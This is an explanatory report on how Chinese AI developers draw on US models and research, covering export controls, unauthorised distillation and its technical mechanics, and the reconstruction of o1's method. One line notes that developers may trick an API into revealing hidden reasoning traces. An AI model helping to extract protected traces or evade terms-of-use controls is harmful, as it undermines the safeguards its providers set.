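# How US AI advances reach Chinese developers, and what this means for the AI race and for slowing down

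## The question and the background it needs

Chinese companies make the strongest AI models outside the United States, partly by training them on the outputs of US models and applying methods that US researchers have published. How much they depend on these outputs and methods now matters for policy, because several heads of US AI companies want to develop AI more slowly, and the usual objection is that China would then overtake the United States.

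On 13 September 2026, a reporter at President Donald Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) contrasts his answer with an appeal made the day before by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had publicly agreed with Amodei.

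The same administration accuses China of copying US models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, run mostly from China, to extract the models' capabilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic makes both arguments too. In a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, it urged democracies to lock in a lead over China and disrupt Chinese efforts to copy American models. Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that not building AI could simply hand it to authoritarian powers. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately developing the most advanced AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping.

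These two claims are in tension, because a developer that relies on copying needs a leader to copy. If Chinese developers owed all their progress to US models, they could match the best American model they could get access to but not pass it, and slower progress at the US frontier would slow China too. If they owed none of it to US models, they would continue at their own speed, and a long enough US slowdown would put China ahead. *America First*, a newsletter essay written after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, also argues that a company can race to keep up and still be unable to take the lead.

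The truth probably lies between these extremes. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that copying from US models gives Chinese developers a boost but is probably not the only, or even the main, reason they stay close (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). So both claims can be partly true, and how far each holds depends on four quantities that can be roughly estimated. These are the lag, or the time between a US model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it; the split between US-derived progress, which depends on American advances, and homegrown progress, which would continue without them; how quickly a new US advance leaks; and how much a lead is worth if it leaks fast. The split is the least certain. *America First* concedes that the evidence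 on it consists mostly of "a few interesting tweets", and asks for someone to measure what share of each new non-US model derives from US ones.

The word "lead" is also unclear. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long.

### What goes into a frontier model

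A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. The frontier models in this report are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, such as essays, proofs or computer code. These models differ from one another mostly in their weights, the numbers set by training. According to Toner, the file containing a leading model's weights is several terabytes. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, alter it and build on it without repeating the months of training work or spending the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars it required.

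Training begins with pretraining, a large stage in which the model predicts each next fragment of text across trillions of words, and each error shifts its weights slightly. This gives the model broad knowledge but does not make it a good assistant. Post-training then teaches it reasoning, tool use, and behaviour. Developers show the model worked examples, rank its competing answers, or set it problems whose solutions a computer can check, and they adjust the weights to make good answers more likely. Many models now write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the final answer. Good post-training material is expensive when experts have to write it, but a strong model can produce millions of examples.

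Toner divides the inputs into computing power, data and algorithms. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips, and developers need it to train, test and run models. The algorithms include the model's design, the recipe for training it and much practical know-how. Some of this can be stated briefly, and a valuable trade secret may fit into a single sentence. Because researchers can carry such knowledge in their heads, and much of the know-how is held there, there is a reason to count people as a separate input.

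### The developers and what they release

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Meta and Musk's xAI also build large models. The three leaders keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through apps and an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. All three judged that Chinese developers had broken their terms of service by using the answers to train competing models. Anthropic has stricter limits than its rivals on who can be a customer. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, said that it bars access from China and, since September 2025, by companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities.

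The best-known Chinese model developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai and MiniMax. The internet companies ByteDance and Tencent are also large players. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights. Some American models are open-weight too, including Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma and a few from OpenAI, but Google and OpenAI don't release the weights of their strongest models. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony given to a House committee in April 2026, attributes the difference largely to commercial aims. American companies earn far more money by charging for access, while free weights bring Chinese companies users around the world, including start-ups in Silicon Valley.

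Free model weights also let US and Chinese developers benefit from each other's research. Economists call this a spillover when the recipient did not pay for the research. *America First* credits Chinese teams with several techniques that are now central to American models.

Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, and doubted that the two countries are in the same race. Some Chinese companies talk of building AI that matches human experts in every field, but policymakers in Beijing care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. American companies also plan to spend far more. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $650 billion for 2026 alone.

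### The limits on China's chips

China is short of compute partly because of money and partly because of US export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the rules in 2023. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies at sites outside China. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restates this requirement.

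In January 2026 the bureau slightly relaxed its rules on exporting chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers the H200, a powerful but no longer top-of-the-range chip from the US company Nvidia, and chips of similar or lower performance. Officials now decide case by case whether to license these exports, which they previously presumed they would refuse. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and a product's shipments to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. Officials still presume they will refuse licences for more powerful chips.

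Few of the chips got through, partly because of Beijing. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but that China then restricted imports to depend less on US technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, while several big internet companies had obtained some 10,000 each. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Chinese-made chips, about half of them from Huawei, took nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, though individually they remain well behind Nvidia's best. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up the Chinese chip industry in the longer term.

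### The channels

American work reaches Chinese developers in at least six ways.

- Model outputs. A developer sends prompts to a US model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This is distillation: training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It is an ordinary technique, which Google uses to make small Gemini models out of large ones. Distillation that breaks the teacher's terms of use or access rules is unauthorised distillation, and US companies also call it "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack".
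- Published research. Papers and technical reports describe how to design and train models, and anyone may use what is in them. Chinese scientists are contributors here as much as readers. Chan notes that they made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. American companies, meanwhile, have pulled back from sharing their most advanced findings.
- Open weights. Chinese developers can download Gemma, Nemotron or Meta's Llama models like anyone else, study them and train them further.
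- People who change jobs. Researchers take what they know from one employer to the next, and sometimes from one country to another.
- Theft. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of economic espionage for taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. Toner also lists a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages and a 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to US developers, though she traces neither to China.
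- Smuggled or rented chips. Chinese companies can use American hardware without importing it, by renting time in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that makes overseas data centres serving Chinese companies identify their end users, as the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported. A week earlier Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in this way and is under suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

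This report is mainly about model outputs and published research, but we can't measure what they contribute without considering the other ways Chinese developers improve their models, because a test score doesn't show what produced it. If a Chinese model matches an American one from some months earlier, its developers may have trained it on the American model's answers, which is called distillation. They may also have read a useful paper, hired someone who knew a technique, rented more Nvidia chips than outsiders realise, or had a good idea of their own. An analyst who attributes the whole result to distillation will expect far too much from a ban on it.

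People who have testified on the subject disagree about how much each factor matters. Chhabra told senators that, of the factors the US can control, access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant one that could let China close the gap. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic attributes how close China has stayed to distillation and to access to US compute, smuggled or rented. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses and would gain from tighter rules, which is some reason to look for other accounts, though not to dismiss its evidence. Chan also lists smuggling, overseas compute and distillation, but begins with Chinese engineers' success in making models more efficient. Toner considers several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, at least as important as distillation.

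The channels also affect one another. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, describes training on US outputs as partly a way to offset the chip controls. When Claude or GPT writes the training data, the computing happens in American data centres, and the Chinese developer can save its own chips for other work. Tighter chip controls may therefore make distillation more attractive.

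Open weights further complicate the count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out in CNAS (2026) that once one Chinese developer has absorbed gains from a US model, others can freely distil them from that developer's open-weight models. They don't need an account with a US company, so this distillation wouldn't appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's logs.

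## How distillation passes on capability

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. A large model, or an average of many models, is accurate but expensive to run for millions of users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small model on both the right answers and the probabilities a large model gave to each possible answer. The small model kept most of the large model's advantage in accuracy.

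### The original method

Their models were classifiers, which sort an input into one of several classes. A classifier gives each class i a score, zᵢ, and turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher value spreads the probabilities more evenly. In the paper's example, a good model is very unlikely to mistake a photo of a BMW for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's scores are 8 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot.

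| Class | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 | 98.2% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 1.8% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

A person labelling the photo would write only "car". The teacher's probabilities also show that cars look more like trucks than like carrots. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities for the wrong answers are so small that they barely affect training, so Hinton and his colleagues raise the temperature.

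The student then learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures its error. The loss has two parts:

L = α T² H(p, q) + (1 − α) H(y, r)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the raised temperature, y is the correct label, and r is the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1. H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ ln bᵢ, which is lowest for a given a when b matches it. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the best results generally came from putting most of the weight on the teacher's part. Raising the temperature divides the teacher's influence on the student's weights by about T², so the formula multiplies the teacher's part by T² to compensate.

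One student might give the same scores as the teacher, while another also gives the car 8 but swaps the scores for the truck and the carrot. Both put 98.2% on the car, so both have a loss of 0.018 on the part that uses the correct label. On the part that uses the teacher's scores, before the factor of T², the first student's loss is 0.83 and the second's is 0.99. Training therefore pushes the second student to rate the truck above the carrot, so it learns something about trucks and carrots from a photo of a car.

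This extra information can help the student a lot. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained on the labels alone, made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large network's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

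### From probabilities to text

A language model makes the same kind of choice at every step, except that its classes are tokens, the fragments of text that could come next. Anyone who holds the model's weights can read the probability of every token, but an API customer usually receives only the text. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, concludes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out distillation in the technical sense. Developers today do something closer to training on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Some researchers still object to calling this "distillation", but the term remains in common use.

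A student can also learn the teacher's probabilities from its text. When a model writes, it normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If a customer asked the teacher in the example about the same photo 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, it would answer "garbage truck" about 180 times and "carrot" about three times. A student trained on all those answers would move towards the same probabilities as one trained on the probabilities directly, but it would need far more examples.

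Many APIs also hide the reasoning trace. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes this as a more serious obstacle that makes standard distillation infeasible when the student has to learn long tasks with tools. A developer who wants traces must trick the API into revealing them or use an open-weight model, whose traces are visible.

### What developers use a teacher for

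The simplest use of a teacher model is to write answers for fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the good ones. This saves paying people to write them. American developers pay experts in mathematics, medicine or finance, through companies such as Scale and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes this use of experts as distilling from humans. The post argues that Chinese companies could hire equally good experts at home but prefer to use models, as Zyphra does, because managing people is slow and expensive.

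Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning sets of this kind contain on the order of a million prompts. He expects them to help most when a developer enters a new field, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which US companies are far ahead. Developers also pay to have a strong model clean up and rewrite data they already have.

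Reasoning traces are more valuable than bare answers to hard problems. The final answer to a competition problem may be a single number, which teaches a student little about how to find it. A trace contains the intermediate steps, the checks and the wrong turns, which spares the developer the search for a way of reasoning that works. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones, so the model first has to find some correct solutions by chance.

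DeepSeek's published figures give an idea of how much a model can learn from a small number of traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its R1 reasoning model, describes a first version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then went back to the same base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand traces, which brought its score to 59.0% before any reinforcement learning. The traces came from R1-Zero and were edited by another DeepSeek model and by people, so DeepSeek had already paid for the reinforcement learning needed to produce them. A developer who gets traces from another company's model avoids that expense.

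A teacher model can also score the student's answers during reinforcement learning. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but it can't judge an essay or a piece of advice, and human raters are expensive. DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers, four times for each pair, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It then used those pairs to train another model to score R1's answers for helpfulness.

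This also works through an API that returns only text. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. For each question, GPT-5.2 compared four of its own answers with eight from the Qwen model and wrote a list of criteria for a good answer. It then marked each of the Qwen model's answers against the list, and training reinforced the ones with the best marks. The Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 24.2% to 65.0%.

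Most of that gain came from having a good marker. When GPT-5.2 wrote its criteria from the question alone, the student still reached 60.8%. In a separate comparison with an open-weight teacher, marking by text closed 74% of the gap between student and teacher on four maths tests, while the usual method of matching probabilities closed 42%. A company that hides its model's probabilities therefore passes on less capability than the original theory suggests, but perhaps not much less.

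Lambert doubts that leading Chinese developers gain much from this. He says that graders in reinforcement learning are messy and that nobody can afford to use the strongest American models as graders. In a large training run, the teacher would have to mark an enormous number of attempts. The experiment by Hong and colleagues does not really contradict him, since it used a small student model and a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of questions. But it suggests that marking could be useful on a small scale, for example to train a specialised model.

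The last use is as a source of tasks. Reinforcement learning needs problems of the right difficulty and reliable ways to check the solutions. To train agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), it also needs simulated workplaces for them to practise in. Lambert says getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues started with ten factual questions and answers and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites that don't publish their test cases, so it had an older DeepSeek model write programs to generate tests. It kept the tests that known correct solutions passed and known wrong ones failed.

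A teacher model that writes problems and the checks for them saves the time of experts who would otherwise do this work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* names the variety and robustness of training environments among the main bottlenecks in reinforcement learning. If that is right, a teacher that can write good tasks may be more useful to an advanced developer than one that supplies answers.

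Developers often chain these uses together, which makes it hard to tell what came from the teacher. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer who uses GPT to create training data for a small model that turns PDF files into clean text. The developer then runs millions of documents through the small model and trains a third model from scratch on the resulting text. Whether the third model is distilled from GPT depends partly on how one defines distillation.

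### From copying style to copying reasoning

In early 2023 it looked as if anyone could copy ChatGPT cheaply. Several groups had fine-tuned small open models on its answers, and the developers of one, Vicuna, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

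However, the training did not improve the students' scores on tests of factual knowledge, programming and exam questions, and sometimes lowered them. Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more ChatGPT answers did not. The students had learned to imitate ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but many of their facts were wrong, and raters without specialist knowledge missed the errors.

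The 6,000 factual questions were the exception. A student trained only on these improved greatly on similar questions and came close to ChatGPT. The paper concluded that copying one skill was feasible, but that copying everything would take a far larger and more varied set of answers, closer in size to the data used for pretraining. It advised developers of open models to build better base models.

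DeepSeek's distillation experiment of January 2025 overturned part of this. The company assembled 804,745 examples with the help of R1. About 600,000 were reasoning problems. For each of these, it generated several solutions and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. It then fine-tuned six open models, four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models, going through the whole set of examples two or three times. It did no reinforcement learning on them.

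The table gives the Qwen results. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, most of them easier than those in AIME, and GPQA Diamond has doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For comparison, the last two rows show a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning but without a teacher, and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that does not write a reasoning trace.

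| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
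| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

A confident style doesn't raise a model's score on AIME, so the students had clearly learned more than ChatGPT's imitators had. On all three tests, the 32-billion-parameter student also beat the version trained without a teacher, even though that version had gone through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The gap on AIME was almost 26 points. DeepSeek concluded that for smaller models, distillation is both cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning.

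The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly puts the amount needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By comparison, DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, some 3,400 times as many, to pretrain the base model behind R1. Distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining. It works because the student already has most of the necessary knowledge and needs to learn how to use it.

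The same analysis by Epoch AI describes the experiment as distillation in the strict sense, with access to R1's probabilities. DeepSeek's own account mentions only fine-tuning on generated text. Such fine-tuning doesn't require the probabilities, so an outsider with an API account could do it if the API shows the reasoning traces.

DeepSeek used almost 30 times as much data as Gudibande and colleagues had in their largest run in 2023. It trained on worked solutions with checked answers, while they had trained their models mostly on chat. It also started from much stronger base models, which the 2023 paper had recommended. DeepSeek didn't vary these three things separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

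The older finding about facts has held up better. The smallest Qwen model beat GPT-4o on both maths tests but scored only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would score 25%. A method of reasoning seems to fit into a small model much more easily than a large body of knowledge does. Epoch AI sees the same weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall.

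### Small students and unsuitable teachers

Smaller models score lower in the table, and the drop is steepest on the hardest maths. The table may even understate the effect of size, because DeepSeek built the two smallest models on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. Other experiments also find that a student model can be too small to benefit fully from distillation. In *Stratos* (2025), students with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters missed the target accuracy in maths even after distillation. In *TeacherGRPO* (2026), students with 270 and 500 million parameters had too little capacity to gain much on competition problems. Epoch AI's analyst would be surprised if a model a hundredth the size of its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

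This limit matters for companies that want a model to run on a phone, but less for the leading Chinese developers, whose main models are large. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters.

The best model is often not the best teacher for distillation. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports an experiment that paired many teachers with many students. Teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, a much smaller Alibaba model. R1 often failed to teach a student with 3 billion parameters well. Teachers from an unrelated family of models also tended to do worse, perhaps because their way of reasoning was too unfamiliar to the student. In *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025), QwQ-32B was again a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher itself.

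Lambert says the teams behind the leading open reasoning datasets have had the same trouble when they tried to switch to stronger teachers. So a developer with access to the newest American model still has to test which of its answers help, and may find that an older or open-weight model is a better teacher. This weakens the assumption that each new American release immediately makes its copiers stronger, but doesn't rule it out, because most of these experiments used fairly small students, and a large student may be better able to learn from a strong teacher.

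### Narrow gains that look broad

A student can match its teacher on the tests closest to its training data and still fall short elsewhere. Maths and code make up three quarters of R1's examples and, because their solutions are long, more than nine tenths of the tokens. They also feature heavily in the benchmarks that developers use to announce new models, so a shortfall in other areas would be easy to miss.

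*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at ByteDance. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters taught one with 8 billion, using three sets of maths problems. On the easier tests, the students reached 99.3% of the teacher's average score. On harder competition problems, they scored 3.7% below their level before training, even though the teacher was better than they were at those too. These students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which gave them more information than an API customer gets.

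The same team tested whether students could combine skills they had learned separately. One student learned programming from one set of examples and how to use long documents from another. It improved at both, but on programming tasks that involved long documents, it did about as well as before training. Across three such combinations, the students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. This is a weakness for a model meant for office or engineering work, where most tasks require several skills at once.

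The losses on harder problems disappeared when Wang and colleagues used both broader training data and a stronger teacher. So part of the narrowness comes from how developers choose their data, and they can reduce it with more queries to the teacher and more work on the prompts.

Other studies disagree about how much training a student in one skill improves its others. The student that Hong and colleagues trained gained 21 to 41 points on four maths tests, but at most 1.6 points on tests of graduate-level science, health advice and following instructions. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), small models learned to act as agents, but their average score on four general tests stayed about the same. By contrast, *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training on maths alone raised a student's score on GPQA, a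 graduate-level science test, from 38.9% to between 54% and 57%, depending on the method. The student's ability to follow instructions hardly changed.

The experiments suggest that reasoning can carry over from maths to science, though not reliably, and that skills with little connection to the training data don't improve. Gains from distillation during pretraining may generalise more widely. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) finds that such distillation improves a model's predictions more on unfamiliar kinds of text than on the kind it trained on. But it can use as much data as pretraining itself, which would be hard for a company to get through another company's API.

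### The student's own practice

Even with good data, imitation leaves a gap between the student model and its teacher that more imitation does not easily close. The student is trained only on situations that the teacher got into. When it works alone, it makes its own mistakes and then has to continue from situations its training never covered. This may not matter in a short answer, but the errors add up in a task with hundreds of steps.

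Reinforcement learning deals with this by training the student on its own attempts. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the two approaches on long tasks in which the student could consult a stronger closed model during training. Students trained to imitate the consulted responses later completed 55.4% of tasks without help, compared with 59.8% for students whose training used the same consultations to score their own attempts. Without the distillation step, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved only 47.5%. The teacher therefore still helped, but it helped more when the student used its responses to improve its own attempts than when it imitated them. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which studies agents that use websites, similarly tries to keep the teacher's guidance close to the student's own situations and writing style.

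This practice is the expensive part for a developer. Interconnects points out that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's attempts, which another company's model can't do for it. The developer also needs the training environments and the software to run thousands of attempts at once. For these reasons, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that the largest gains in Chinese models come from their own reinforcement learning, and that teacher data mainly provides a head start.

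R1-Zero is the best evidence that a developer can do without the head start, but DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model had seen many worked solutions during pretraining, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI models. DeepSeek therefore also tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before the first reasoning model existed. With reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. A newer Qwen model of the same size scored much higher, at 55.5%, after training on R1's outputs.

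How much a developer needs a teacher depends on how strong its own base model is. At 7 and 32 billion parameters, models that learned from a teacher did much better than those that didn't. At 671 billion, reinforcement learning alone brought R1-Zero to within two points of the finished R1 on AIME. This holds for maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. In fields where only a good judge can tell whether an answer is right, DeepSeek still relied on human annotation and model graders, and a strong outside teacher may remain useful for longer.

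Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. Some of the remaining distillation doesn't involve American models, because several developers now train their own specialist models, in maths and programming for example, and then distil these into a single model.

A student model can also surpass its teacher. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, the student outscored the small expert model that taught it, which scored 51.8% on GPQA. A student that only imitates its teacher will usually stay behind, but it can overtake the teacher if it starts from a strong base model and continues with its own reinforcement learning.

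## How published research passes on methods

Distillation gives a developer some of a model's abilities, but not the methods that produced them. Chinese developers learned many of these methods from papers that American companies published. They worked out others from announcements that revealed very little.

### What a publication can contain

Publications differ in how much work they save the reader.

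| What the developer publishes | What the reader gains | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A result, such as a test score | Proof that the goal is reachable | Find an approach, test it and train a model |
| The idea behind the result | An approach worth trying | Work out the details by experiment and train a model |
| The full recipe | Formulas, settings and the order of the steps | Collect data, build the software, adjust the settings and train a model |
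| Code and weights | A working model | Adapt the model and pay for the compute to run it |

Even a result without the method behind it can help other developers. Epoch AI compares this to the first four-minute mile, because once one company has made a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and try harder.

Developers can learn about an idea by reading a paper, but testing whether it works in a large model takes a lot of compute. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. If MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, could learn everything they needed from American publications, they could skip most of this work. Yet Epoch AI finds that they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. After the experiments, a final run might take another three months, while the leading developers continue to improve their own models.

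The same method can also be less useful to a developer with little compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. In this example, the design makes a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A reader who tries such a method on a small model could wrongly conclude that it barely helps.

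Open weights save developers the most work, though far from all of it. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* reports that people in the industry said in early 2026 that Moonshot had built Kimi K2.5 on the foundations of DeepSeek-V3, and Z.ai had built GLM-5 on those of a later version. One said that months of in-house experiments could still produce worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. The newsletter did not verify these claims, and it notes that Moonshot pretrained K2.5 further on about 15 trillion tokens. That is as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

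### What American companies gave away

Epoch AI lists modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models among the field's most notable innovations, and credits all three to OpenAI and Google. The companies published the first two openly.

Google researchers described the Transformer in a 2017 paper. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a model weigh the earlier tokens in a text when it predicts the next one. Almost every large language model, including Chinese ones, now uses a version of this design. Because the paper set out the whole architecture, a researcher in Beijing could start working on it as soon as one in California.

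In January 2020, OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws, which showed that a language model's loss falls predictably with more parameters, data and compute. This gave readers a reason to risk money on a large training run and a way to forecast its result from smaller ones.

*DeepSeek-R1* cites the scaling-law paper in its opening lines, along with American work on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps. Its reinforcement learning method simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. DeepSeek therefore started from American ideas that had been free to use for years.

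### AlphaFold 2: most of the way in seven months

An outline of a method can be enough for a skilled team to work from. In late 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Outsiders knew that it predicted a structure directly from a set of related protein sequences, that it used attention, and that one module handled rotations of the molecule consistently. They did not know the detailed architecture, the loss functions or the training techniques.

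A small academic team used this outline to build its own system, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months, and published on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely its predictions matched the true structures, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. By a rough estimate, it used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. The ten-point gap may therefore come partly from the smaller training run and partly from the details that DeepMind had not yet released.

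### How o1's secret got out

OpenAI was more guarded about o1, the first reasoning model, which it announced on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74.4% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. It describes the method in only a few sentences, which say that large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of its chain of thought. Two graphs show that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. OpenAI gave no algorithm, dataset or model size, and it hid the raw reasoning traces from users, partly for "competitive advantage".

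Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* traces the first leak about the project to November 2023, ten months before the announcement. After the announcement, outsiders searched the few sentences OpenAI had published for clues to how o1 worked. *o1 a technical primer* describes one possible reconstruction, in which o1 ran no separate search program and reinforcement learning had made the model better at exploring different lines of reasoning within its own text.

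Other guesses were less useful. CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner heads, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning written by people, but DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a developer could do without such examples.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 (Live Science, *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months*), 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 math competition, slightly above the 79.2% scored by the December version of o1. On the 2025 competition, whose problems did not exist when DeepSeek trained R1, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

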